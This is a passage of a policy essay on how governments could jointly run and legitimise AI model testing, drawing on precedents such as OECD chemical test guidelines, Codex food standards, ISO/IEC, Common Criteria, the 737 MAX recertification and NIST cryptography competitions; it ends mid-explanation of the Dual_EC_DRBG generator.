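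A government that wants to protect its AI company could propose a test that favors that company's model. For example, it might choose obscure questions about local law and then claim that foreign models are unsafe. The host can reduce this risk by running the test on every model, including those from the country that proposed it, and reporting the score separately. A bad score on one country's law would then matter mainly in that country.

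Excluding the government wouldn't remove the danger, because it could still impose the test at its own border without experts from other countries checking it first. The American center's duty to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation suggests such disputes are likely with or without a joint body.

#### More leaks

The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit who runs the tests and reads the transcripts, but a much weaker reason to limit who chooses which harms to test for. Governments can discuss whether to test for payment fraud, for example, without seeing any of the test tasks.

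Secrecy conflicts with trust because a government that sees less of the evidence has less reason to accept the result. Member governments could choose one or two among them to inspect the evidence for everyone. The others would still have to trust those inspectors, but they would have helped choose them.

#### Votes without responsibility

Some states might vote on a pass mark without bearing the consequences. A country with no frontier developer loses no domestic jobs or tax revenue if a strict mark blocks a model. It might also vote for a lax mark to get cheap access, and leave others to deal with an attack. The developer's home state has distorted incentives too, because it receives much of the income from the model while some of the harm falls abroad.

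The objection is strongest against giving every state an equal vote on a rule that binds everyone. Scharpf suggests avoiding similar deadlocks in the EU by letting groups of member states adopt rules that apply only to themselves. Governments could likewise share the measurements and set their own pass marks for use at home. This wouldn't settle whether the developer should release the model at all, since a release in one country can cause harm in others.

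### The paradox of participation

Governments can join a project without gaining much influence over it. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, calls this the "paradox of participation", a term from earlier work. An organisation includes people from poorer countries, perhaps in proportion to their numbers, but gives them no more control over resources, the agenda or decisions. Inclusion may then serve mainly to improve the organisation's image.

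Something similar happens in AI projects outside government. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article published by the OECD, cites a review of 80 projects that invited the public or other outsiders to take part. The vast majority consulted particular communities about narrow details and gave them no real power to decide.

The Network's record partly fits this description. In the February 2025 exercise, members discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore built the instruments for scoring them, as Adan and colleagues point out. With this arrangement, a government could agree to test for fraud and then find that the scoring rules miss the kind of fraud it had in mind.

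Png wants countries in the Global South to have more than a consulting role, and to challenge exclusionary arrangements, provide expertise on how risks appear locally and propose other ways to govern AI. She also warns against treating these countries as a single bloc, since their political systems and interests differ widely. One test of a new member's influence is whether a proposal it made has ever changed the list of harms, the scoring rules or the budget when the leading institutes initially wanted something else.

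### An experiment on what the public accepts

Surveys alone can't easily show whether fair procedures make people trust an institution, because people who already trust it may assume its procedures are fair. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, avoided this problem with an experiment, surveying about 5,700 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States between September and November 2016.

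They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of six other groups of about 820 each. Each of the six groups read a short, favourable statement about an international organisation, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. They did this for three cases: the UN's work on security, the UN's work on climate change, and the IMF. The table shows how much higher average confidence was in each group than in the control group, across all three cases.

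| Quality described | Type | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Makes decisions openly | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Distributes benefits equally | Performance | 0.383 |
| Solves problems effectively | Performance | 0.368 |
| Gives members an equal say | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six increases were statistically significant. The three statements about procedure raised confidence by 0.38 points on average and the three about performance by 0.43, so neither kind clearly mattered more. The largest increase was noticeable but still only about half a point on the scale, similar to the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group.

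The results varied by subject. Five of the six statements had a significant effect for the IMF, but only the two about democracy did for security, and none did for climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of organisations with more power over states, such as the IMF. People may also have had firmer opinions about climate policy so soon after the Paris Agreement. Splitting the data by subject also made effects harder to detect.

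An equal say had the smallest effect, which seems to weaken the case for giving every government a vote. But Dellmuth and colleagues also cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations lose legitimacy when they give powerful states special privileges. Both findings could be right if people resent privilege more than they reward equality. The experiment used only favourable statements, and people generally react more strongly to bad news.

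The experiment measured ordinary citizens' opinions of well-known organisations. Officials deciding whether to rely on an AI test can read the full report and may care much more about its accuracy. Public opinion still matters to them, because a minister may have to defend the decision to voters. For that purpose, the findings favour a testing body that works openly and quickly and also gets good results.

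### Which decisions need broad consent

Scharpf argues that a policy needs more justification when it threatens interests that people care about deeply. Buchanan and Keohane describe the opposite extreme, such as a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Nobody much minds which side, so the choice raises no question of legitimacy.

For some choices in AI testing, such as the file format for transcripts, it matters little which option governments pick as long as they all use the same one. Other choices have answers that experts can check, such as how many tasks a test needs for a given margin of error, or whether a scoring script works. A vote would not improve those answers. Broad consent matters for deciding which harms count, which of them to test for when money is short, and how much risk people should have to accept.

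A single result often involves both kinds of decision. Suppose the limit on a hacking test is 40% and a model scores 37%, with a margin of error of ±7 points. The model passes if only its score must be below the limit, but it fails if the whole margin must be, because its true success rate could be as high as 44%. Statisticians can calculate the margin, but they can't decide who should bear the risk of a mistake, which falls more on the public under the first rule and more on the developer under the second.

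Choices that look technical can involve judgements about harm. When a model gives a warning and then helps anyway, as models did in the Network's language tests, someone has to decide whether the answer counts as safe. Scharpf finds a similar problem in the EU, where supporters described opening markets as a technical improvement that benefited everyone, even though it destroyed many jobs. Testing bodies should therefore publish their marking rules in draft, so that other governments can object to these judgements before testing begins.

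### Small clubs, regional groups and universal bodies

No single form of membership suits all of these decisions. The table compares three, and a well-designed body could avoid some of the weaknesses.

| | Small club | Regional group | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a say | A few governments, usually those with the most expertise | Neighbours, often with shared languages or markets | Every state, though powerful ones may dominate |
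| Procedure | Quick to agree, hard for outsiders to challenge | Strong if the region has common laws and courts | Formally equal, but slow |
| Results | Skilled testing, with gaps in local knowledge | Good local tests, often without early access to models | Better at spreading warnings and shared terms than at running tests |
| Secrecy | Easiest to protect | Depends on trust between members | Hardest to protect |

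A club has the strongest claim when its decisions affect only its members. Decisions about frontier models rarely meet that condition, because companies sell the models worldwide. A club of American allies would also leave out China, whose companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas suggests that small, like-minded groups could settle norms that others later adopt. This has worked for some weapons, but Chesterman, in a review of Maas's book, objects that it takes time the rest of the world may not have.

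The rules for joining a testing club can also affect its legitimacy. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests choosing participants for international AI summits by factors such as technical ability, research infrastructure, experience in governing AI and geographical diversity. The first three favour countries that are already ahead. A testing club could avoid this by also admitting governments that supply a language or type of test that nobody else can.

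A regional group has a better claim to speak for the people its tests affect, and its members can share scarce specialists. But one member can still dominate the region, and a test in the region's main language may leave out smaller languages.

A universal body would give the most governments a say, but Chesterman recalls that there was neither support nor money for an ambitious one when the UN discussed global AI governance at its 2024 Summit of the Future. A universal forum could still debate which harms matter without running any tests, and it would need little secret information to do so. A club with access to the models could then explain publicly which of the forum's priorities it had tested and why it had left out the others.

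## How international standards bodies adopt national proposals and test methods

Governments have already agreed on shared tests and rules for chemicals, food, electronics and banks. The bodies they use differ in who can propose a test or rule, how members approve it and what makes countries comply. Chemical testing is the closest precedent for AI, because governments agree on test methods and then have to accept each other's results.

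### Chemical tests and the duty to accept data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes Test Guidelines for chemicals. Each guideline describes a test in enough detail for laboratories anywhere to do it the same way. In 1981 the OECD's governing Council adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. The decision requires governments to accept another country's safety data on a chemical if the laboratory used a Test Guideline and followed the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover matters such as calibrating equipment and archiving results. Countries outside the OECD can join the arrangement and then help decide on new guidelines.

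OECD (2009) describes how a national proposal becomes a guideline:

1. **Proposal.** Each country has a national coordinator. Scientists, companies and campaign groups can all propose a test, but a coordinator normally has to submit it. The form asks which regulators need the test, how reliable it is, and whether it would save money or spare animals.
2. **Decision to start.** The coordinators meet once a year and accept the project, accept it on conditions or decline it. They must give reasons for declining. Acceptance has to be unanimous, according to *Chemical carcinogen safety testing*.
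3. **Validation.** Laboratories show that the test is reliable and relevant to its purpose, if possible through a ring trial, in which several of them run the same test and compare results.
4. **Comments.** Countries usually get 6 to 12 weeks to comment on a draft, and the OECD treats silence as agreement. Each coordinator sends a national position with the experts' own comments attached. The public can comment too.
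5. **Adoption.** The coordinators approve the final text by consensus, two committees review it and the Council adopts it. From that day, the duty to accept data covers the new test.

If countries disagree about the science, OECD staff can call a small meeting of experts who speak only for themselves. Once agreement looks possible, the staff can call a second meeting, where experts also represent their governments. AI institutes could hold meetings in the same order, so that specialists can discuss a scoring rule freely before anyone has to defend a national position.

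Ring trials catch faults that a single laboratory can't see. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* describes a test for chemicals that act on the estrogen receptor. The test seemed repeatable in the lead laboratory but failed in others, so its developers had to produce a more stable cell line. The Network's 2024 pilot found the fault in Singapore's mathematics score in much the same way.

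Pohl, Morel and colleagues (2025) advise scientists in *Setting off on the right path* to stop trying to create the best possible method and instead aim for the minimum a regulator needs to make a decision. A simple method is cheaper and easier to transfer between laboratories. The equipment should also be available around the world, because standards bodies don't want to give one supplier a monopoly. An AI test that works only with one company's automated judge would be a poor candidate for a standard by this rule.

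Validation is expensive, and research grants often end before it is finished. According to the OECD, the national coordinators have called for an "urgent mobilisation" of national and regional resources to show that methods developed in single laboratories are reliable. A government that proposes an AI test in its own language would have the same difficulty, because other institutes would need to spend staff time on a test that mainly benefits that government's citizens.

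Despite the duty to accept data, a regulator won't necessarily rely on a result just because the study followed a Test Guideline. *Critical appraisal of the European Commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* points out that the regulator still judges whether the data are relevant to its question. Two countries can therefore use the same study and reach different decisions about a chemical. If countries shared AI measurements but set their own pass marks, they could likewise reach different decisions about the same model.

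The arrangement lasts partly because it saves money. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates the total savings from its work on chemicals at more than €309 million a year. A 2010 OECD estimate was about €177 million a year after costs. Both are the organisation's own figures and cover more than the acceptance of data, though that is a major source of the savings. Companies save by not repeating tests in each country. A frontier AI developer facing separate tests in a dozen countries would have a similar reason to support a shared test.

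### Food standards and a vote decided by two

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization (WHO). Any member state of either agency can join, and each member has one vote. Members must try to reach consensus, and may vote on a standard only if that fails.

A government or a Codex committee usually makes the proposal, with a timetable that should not normally exceed five years. The proposal then goes through eight steps. The Commission approves the work, its secretariat arranges a draft, governments comment and a specialist committee revises the text. At Step 5 the Commission decides whether to adopt it as a draft standard. Governments then comment again, the committee revises the text again, and the Commission makes the final decision at Step 8.

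Separate groups of independent scientists assess the risks. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis*, the Commission and its committees advise on how to manage those risks. AI testing has a similar distinction between measuring what a model can do and deciding how much danger to accept.

The dispute over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs grow faster and keeps them lean, shows how hard that distinction is to maintain. The independent scientists had assessed limits for traces of the drug in meat, such as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, but the limits had been stuck at Step 8 since 2010. After members failed to agree in 2011, the US trade representative's office said in a statement that politics should not "cloud the decisions" of a food safety authority.

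The Commission finally voted on the limits in July 2012. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records three votes. Members decided by 92 to 41 to vote in secret, as the EU had asked, then by 68 to 64 to proceed, and then by 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Seven members abstained from the last vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

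The American delegates reported that the science was settled except on a limit for lung tissue, and that opponents mainly cited consumers' concerns. This is one side's account, since their government wanted the limits. The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that EU ministers later deplored the decision and stressed that the EU still banned growth promoters like ractopamine and meat from animals treated with them.

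The scientists could estimate how a given residue would affect a person's health, but they couldn't decide whether consumers' other objections should count. An AI institute could face the same problem if every member accepted its measurements but some objected to a model for reasons its test didn't cover. The secret ballot also made it harder for citizens to find out how their government had voted.

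Codex members argued at the same meeting about whether to ask the scientists to study another drug, zilpaterol. The EU and others opposed this as a waste of money, since the EU would block consensus on any limit. The United States replied that nobody should prejudge the outcome before the scientific assessment. The Commission approved the study after a legal adviser pointed out that it had always approved such studies for drugs that met the criteria. The host of AI tests would likewise benefit from running any test that meets its criteria, even if some members have already said they will ignore the result.

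Codex also allows regional standards. All members can comment on them, but only countries in the region can vote. Under a similar rule, countries that share a language could adopt an AI test without needing votes from governments that have no use for it.

### ISO, IEC and their committee on AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations with one national member body per country. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). By then it had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more.

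Most of this early work dealt with AI in general, including terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. SC 42 has also worked on ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems that includes a part on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

An AI institute usually can't propose a standard, because another organisation already represents its country. It has to persuade that organisation to propose the standard, or to nominate someone from the institute to the working group that writes the text. Experts in these groups are supposed to give technical opinions and disregard national interests. But the national bodies that nominate them mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and depend on outsiders, often from companies, which gives industry a chance to dominate. As advisers, AI institutes could be a useful counterweight to industry.

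Once the committee agrees on the technical content, the draft goes to a vote. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment (ISO, 2020). The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If SC 42's 39 participating members were the only ones to vote, a draft would need 26 votes in favour, and ten against would block it. The ractopamine limits would have failed under this rule, because 49% of the yes and no votes were against them.

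ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and most cost money to read. A standard doesn't oblige anyone to accept another country's test results. For example, the Common Criteria is an ISO/IEC standard for the security of computer products, but governments needed a separate agreement to recognise each other's certificates.

### How trade law gives voluntary standards legal weight

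Codex standards are also voluntary until a country puts them into its own law, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*. Governments still fought over a Codex limit for ractopamine because it would help meat exporters challenge import bans at the World Trade Organization (WTO), Agri-Pulse (2012) reported.

The WTO's agreement on food safety measures names Codex as a source of international standards. A country whose rules conform to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. A country can set stricter rules but may have to justify them scientifically.

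Most other products fall under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995. It requires governments to base mandatory technical rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. If a rule follows the standard and serves an accepted purpose, such as protecting health or national security, the WTO presumes that it doesn't create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

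Suppose a country required imported medical devices that contain AI to pass a safety test in Kiswahili. If an international standard tested only in English, the country might have to explain why it also needed a Kiswahili test. It would have a good argument, since an English test can miss failures that affect its patients. If the standard already included a procedure for adding languages, the country could follow it and be in a stronger legal position.

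This treaty doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international. A WTO committee agreed in 2000 that international standards should come from an open and transparent process that seeks consensus and takes account of developing countries. The Network has only ten members, so a test method that it alone approved might not qualify as an international standard. The treaty covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, which falls under different rules. The treaty would therefore matter more for AI inside cars and medical devices than for access to a chatbot.

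### Clubs that write rules for everyone else

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are small groups that set rules which countries outside them also follow. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends both as models for AI because banks and governments face consequences for breaking the rules.

Central bank governors from the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after several bank failures. Brookings wrongly dates it to after the 2008 financial crisis. The error affects the comparison with AI institutes, because the committee had worked together for more than 30 years before it wrote Basel III in response to that crisis, while the first AI institutes date only from late 2023.

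The Basel Committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors. They propose rules, publish drafts for comment and decide by consensus. The rules have no legal force in a country until it adopts them, but many countries outside the committee adopt them because investors and foreign regulators expect it. The committee also reviews its members' laws and publishes the results. In 2014 it judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with Basel III, yet the EU kept some of the exceptions, which suggests that public criticism has limited power over a member that large.

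The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through regional groups. Teams of officials from other countries assess what each country's laws require and whether they work in practice. FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat customers in those countries as riskier, so payments become slower and more expensive.

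A country outside these clubs can comment on a draft or speak through a regional group, but it cannot vote on the final rule. It complies mainly because it needs access to banks in the members' financial centres. An AI club could create similar pressure by, for example, telling hospitals and banks in member countries to buy only models that had passed its tests.

That pressure would work best on developers that need the members' customers. It would work badly on the United States, which is home to most frontier developers and could stop them from cooperating, as it briefly did with Britain. A club led by the United States would have more power over everyone else but would be unlikely to use it against American companies. AI institutes could more easily adopt the peer reviews. A visiting team could check whether an institute keeps foreign tests secret and monitors its experiments, then publish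 its findings without threatening penalties.

### Tests that expire before a standard is ready

Standards bodies work much more slowly than some AI testing may require. Developers release new models every few months, and leaks or rapid progress can make a test useless, so some tests may need replacing every quarter.

Pohl and colleagues estimate that an OECD Test Guideline takes two to five years on average and an ISO standard about three. *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* reports that developing a guideline often takes more than ten years, including the earlier research, and that adoption alone takes at least two. A test replaced every quarter would go through eight versions in two years and 20 in five. ISO's 12-week vote alone would last almost as long as one version.

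Laboratory work isn't always the main cause of the delay. The ring trial for KeratinoSens, a chemical test, took less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the OECD didn't adopt the method until 2015. Another test, kDPRA, completed its ring trial and was adopted within three years. Delays often begin when developers send a test to other laboratories before it is ready. This is another reason for AI institutes to try their own tests on an open-weight model first.

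Political disagreement can delay standards even longer. When Codex members voted on ractopamine in 2012, limits for a hormone given to dairy cows had been held at Step 8 since 1995.

The OECD and Codex both have faster routes. If regulators urgently need a test, OECD coordinators can decide on it in writing without waiting for the annual meeting. Codex members can choose, by a two-thirds majority, an accelerated procedure that skips the second round of comments. But neither route would reliably produce a new test every three months.

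A standard can last longer if it describes how to make and run a test but leaves out the tasks. It could specify how experts check a translation, how people check an automated judge and what the report must include. A smaller group could then replace the secret tasks each quarter under those rules. Similarly, an ISO standard defines the system of country codes, and a maintenance agency updates the list when a country changes its name.

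An AI test also has to be quick to withdraw. The OECD deletes a guideline through the same procedure it uses to adopt one, which is reasonable for an outdated chemical test that does no immediate harm. But a leaked AI test could give regulators false confidence within weeks, so the institute that runs it should be able to suspend it at once and explain its reasons to the other governments afterwards.

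The Network is faster than the formal standards bodies, and published its guidance seven months after the San Diego meeting. But nobody has to follow the guidance or accept results from tests that follow it.

### Where AI institutes should take their proposals

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write AI standards. It rates how quickly each could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its work and how much technical knowledge it has.

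| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

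*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* recommends using all three routes. Allied institutes could write a standard quickly and later submit it to SC 42 for wider approval. Talks between the United States and China would focus on standards that build trust.

The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. If the allies set safety thresholds, as suggested, the group rated lowest for legitimacy would make the decision that most needs broad consent. Countries with similar values may find it easier to agree on acceptable risk, but their thresholds would also affect outsiders if developers used them to decide whether to release models worldwide.

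It is also odd to give interpretability methods to the group with the least expertise, especially since NIST had listed the subject as needing more basic research before it could be standardised. SC 42 seems better suited to settling terminology, report formats and rules for documenting a test, where wide use matters more than speed.

The recommendations also date from 2024, before the American institute missed the Network's largest joint test and the White House restricted British access to new models. The allies may now find it harder to agree on thresholds. The Network still seems suited to working on detailed test methods, since its members have already learned from running tests together. The members could send the parts that change slowly to SC 42, where countries such as Brazil and India also have a vote.

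### What could transfer to AI testing

The table lists the practices that AI institutes could adopt from each precedent and the features that would fit badly.

| Precedent | What transfers | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Test Guidelines | National coordinators, reasons for rejecting a proposal, ring trials, a duty to accept data without accepting the verdict | Adoption over several years; slow deletion; published methods that reveal every detail of a test |
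| Codex | Scientific assessment separate from decisions about risk; regional standards; two rounds of comments | Narrow majority votes on values; secret ballots; drafts that can wait for years |
| ISO/IEC | Shared terms and report formats; approval thresholds that require broad support; a maintenance group for frequent updates | A full vote on each new set of tasks; standards that testers have to buy |
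| Basel Committee and FATF | Peer review of how institutes work; published findings; regional groups that include more countries | Market penalties against the home state of most developers; rules for outsiders who have no vote |
| WTO rules | A legal reason to use open international standards; room to depart from them when they don't suit local needs | Clear coverage of models sold as online services; any right to test an unreleased model |

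## Certifying secret or foreign-made technology: security products, aircraft and cryptography

Any country can buy a chemical or a piece of pork and test it. It is much harder to check a security product whose maker keeps the design secret, an airliner built abroad, or a cipher written by another country's intelligence agency. Governments have relied on each other's work in all three fields, and in aviation and cryptography that trust later broke down.

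### Common Criteria: accepting another country's certificate

The Common Criteria is the ISO/IEC standard for the security of computer products such as firewalls, smart cards and encrypted drives. A company pays a government-approved private laboratory to check a product against written security requirements. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept that certificate without seeing the source code or design documents that the laboratory examined.

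Some Common Criteria members issue certificates and others only agree to recognise them, as Common Criteria India's *International Partners* explains. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) reports 18 national schemes issuing certificates in March 2023 and 36 members in August 2025, so roughly half the members recognise certificates without issuing any. Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus joined as non-issuing members in 2025. A member can start issuing later, as Poland did in 2023, about four years after joining.

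Members can also stop issuing certificates. Britain did so in 2019 because few companies or customers wanted British certificates, and because it thought that testing individual products mattered less than good design and a quick response to threats. It still recognises other members' certificates and helps write the requirements. New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in 2021. A government with a small AI institute could take a similar role, helping to design the tests and accepting other governments' results.

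#### How members check each other

Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other members observe its certification body handling real products, and they repeat the check every few years. They see how the body responds when a laboratory's evidence is weak, which they couldn't learn from its written procedures. Members of the AI Network could observe each other's evaluations in the same way, though for a closed model the developer, and perhaps its home state, would have to let the observers in.

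Members also write many of the requirements together. A protection profile lists what a type of product must do to be secure. Governments, companies and laboratories draft "collaborative" profiles jointly and open them to public comment. A few governments can start the process. In October 2016, for example, the Swedish and German certification bodies published a short statement of the security that databases need. A technical community took more than three and a half years to turn it into a full profile, published in June 2020, but writing a short statement of needs would be an easy way for a government to propose an AI test.

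#### What members don't have to accept

The Common Criteria (CC) standard has seven levels of assurance. Higher levels require more evidence about the design and more determined attempts to break the product. Members used to recognise each other's results up to level 4. Under rules agreed in 2014, they recognise evaluations that follow a collaborative profile, and otherwise only results up to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency. If a certificate goes higher, other members recognise it only up to the limit.

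Members therefore agreed to narrow what they accept automatically, even after years of working together. The change makes sense because results are easier to compare when every laboratory follows the same detailed profile, and at higher levels more depends on the skill of the people attacking the product. AI elicitation also depends on the testers' skill, so institutes could begin by recognising each other's results on fixed, jointly written tests and leave out open-ended searches for dangerous abilities.

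The arrangement published by Common Criteria also has a national security exception. A government that wants to use a product to protect classified or similarly restricted information may refuse to recognise the certificate "in respect of that application only". This narrow exception lets a defence ministry insist on its own tests without casting doubt on the certificate for hospitals or banks. An AI agreement without such an exception would probably lose the governments with the most sensitive uses.

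Countries with closer ties can go further. The EU now has its own certification scheme based on the same standard. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, describes a procedure from March 2025 for running that scheme alongside the wider arrangement.

The comparison with AI is weakest on what the laboratory checks. A laboratory can test a firewall against each item on its maker's list of what it should block, but nobody can write a complete list of what a frontier model should and shouldn't do. Testers also often look for abilities the developer doesn't know about. A Common Criteria certificate stays on the active list for five years, while a developer may replace a model within months. An AI certificate would have to name the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and lapse when either changed.

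### Aircraft: the 737 MAX and the end of automatic deference

The country where a company designs an airliner is called the state of design. That country's aviation authority examines the design and issues a type certificate. Importing countries then validate the certificate, usually by checking selected parts of the examination instead of repeating all of it. Boeing's state of design is the United States, whose authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

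Other countries had good reasons to trust the FAA. By 2019, only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years. When the FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013, other countries largely let it decide when the aircraft could fly again, according to Hart's *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* (2019).

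The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, MCAS pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed a day later, and the FAA grounded it the day after that, on 13 March.

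#### What the international review found

The FAA then asked foreign regulators to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team had members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. None of its FAA members had worked on the MAX certification. Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, led the team without pay from the FAA. He told the Senate that no aviation regulator had volunteered for such a review before and published the result.

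The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes several connected failures:

- The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff. Delegation is normal in aviation, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.
- The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few experienced engineers, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who made decisions on the FAA's behalf.
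- Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development without consistently updating the safety analysis. The documents submitted to the FAA were fragmented and never assessed MCAS as a whole.
- A decision to remove MCAS from the draft manual for pilots left the FAA board that assessed training needs only partly aware of what it did.

The FAA had followed its own rule for modified aircraft, which requires a manufacturer to reassess the parts it has changed and anything they affect. Other parts can keep their earlier approval. Some of the requirements that applied to the MAX dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737. The team concluded that the rule worked for separate changes but not for their combined effect. The EU's Code of Practice for AI carries a similar risk, because it lets a company skip outside testing if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. Several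 small changes to a model's training, tools and safeguards could each look harmless but together produce a dangerous system.

The review took about five months, including four weeks of meetings in person. It was quick partly because the team's members didn't have to agree. The FAA had asked for each member's recommendations whether or not the others supported them, so nobody could delay the report by withholding approval. But the FAA did not let the review decide whether the MAX could fly again, and the team relied on what the FAA and Boeing showed it. The team also had no maintenance experts, so it did not judge whether the aircraft's design suited maintenance crews.

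#### The checks EASA made itself

EASA refused to rely on the FAA's findings alone before letting the 737 MAX fly again. According to Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety*, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes itself and complete a broader design review, investigators had to understand the two crashes well enough, and pilots had to be adequately trained. The review went well beyond MCAS to cover the displays, alerts, autopilot and the systems that measure airspeed and angle (Insurance Journal, 2019).

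About 20 EASA experts worked on the Boeing 737 MAX for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). The agency ran its own test flights and simulator sessions. It cleared the MAX to return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Its director said the agency "did not rely on others to do this for us", according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Canada also ran its own test flights, and China did not approve the modifications until December 2021.

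EASA also got Boeing to promise a "synthetic sensor", which the FAA had not required before the aircraft's return. This software gives the aircraft another way to check its sensor readings. Fortune (2020) reported that it would take up to two years to develop. EASA let the aircraft fly in the meantime because it judged the other changes sufficient. A foreign AI tester could likewise separate faults that a developer must fix before release from improvements that can wait.

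#### How far this applies to AI

EASA had leverage because Boeing needed its approval to sell to European airlines and had to supply an aircraft for it to test. No American order stopped Boeing from cooperating, but the disputes of 2026 showed that foreign AI institutes can't count on developers being free to cooperate. EASA could also assign a team to a single aircraft that was more than half the size of the EU AI Office's whole evaluation unit. Even with enough staff, an AI institute couldn't spend 20 months on one model.

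One of Hart's arguments applies especially well to AI. The earlier groundings involved mechanical faults, which are the same wherever an aircraft flies. The MAX crashes also depended on how pilots reacted when the software failed, and each country trains and licenses its own pilots. He concluded that all these countries must therefore take part in decisions to ground such an aircraft or return it to service. The harm a model does can likewise depend on local conditions, such as its users' language and the services it connects to.

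The 737 MAX's failures were also obvious because two aircraft crashed, whereas investigators may never find out that an AI model helped a criminal plan an attack. Governments that wait for an equally obvious failure before checking models themselves could therefore wait too long.

### Cryptography: open competitions and a suspected back door

NIST, the American agency that houses the US AI institute, also publishes encryption standards. It writes them for the US government, but companies and governments around the world use them. American law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which protects American secrets and tries to read those of other countries. Foreign users therefore need a way to tell whether a standard also protects them from the NSA.

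#### AES and the post-quantum standards

NIST's best response to distrust of the NSA has been to hold open competitions. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 candidates, published them and asked everyone, including rival teams, to try to break them. Five became finalists. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA reviewed the finalists but had not designed the winner, and anyone who distrusted the agency could read years of public analysis from outside it.

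NIST ran a similar process for ciphers and digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. Teams submitted 82 proposals by the 2017 deadline, and NIST published the first three standards in 2024. It told entrants to explain where any fixed numbers in their designs came from, to help rule out hidden weaknesses. Public attacks also broke two designs that had survived years of earlier study. In 2022 one researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke SIKE, which was still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core.

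A cipher can stay secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. The tasks in an AI test, like the key, often have to stay secret, so open competitions would mainly suit other parts of testing, such as scoring methods, testing software and ways to check an automated judge. The competitions could use old tasks that institutes no longer need to keep secret.

#### How the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG would work

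Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't guess. A generator produces a long series of numbers from a small secret one. An attacker who can predict the series can usually work out the encryption keys too. The NSA contributed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, to American and international standards in the 2000s.

It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. If s is the generator's secret state and x(·) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, each step works like this:

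output = x(sQ), with 16 bits removed

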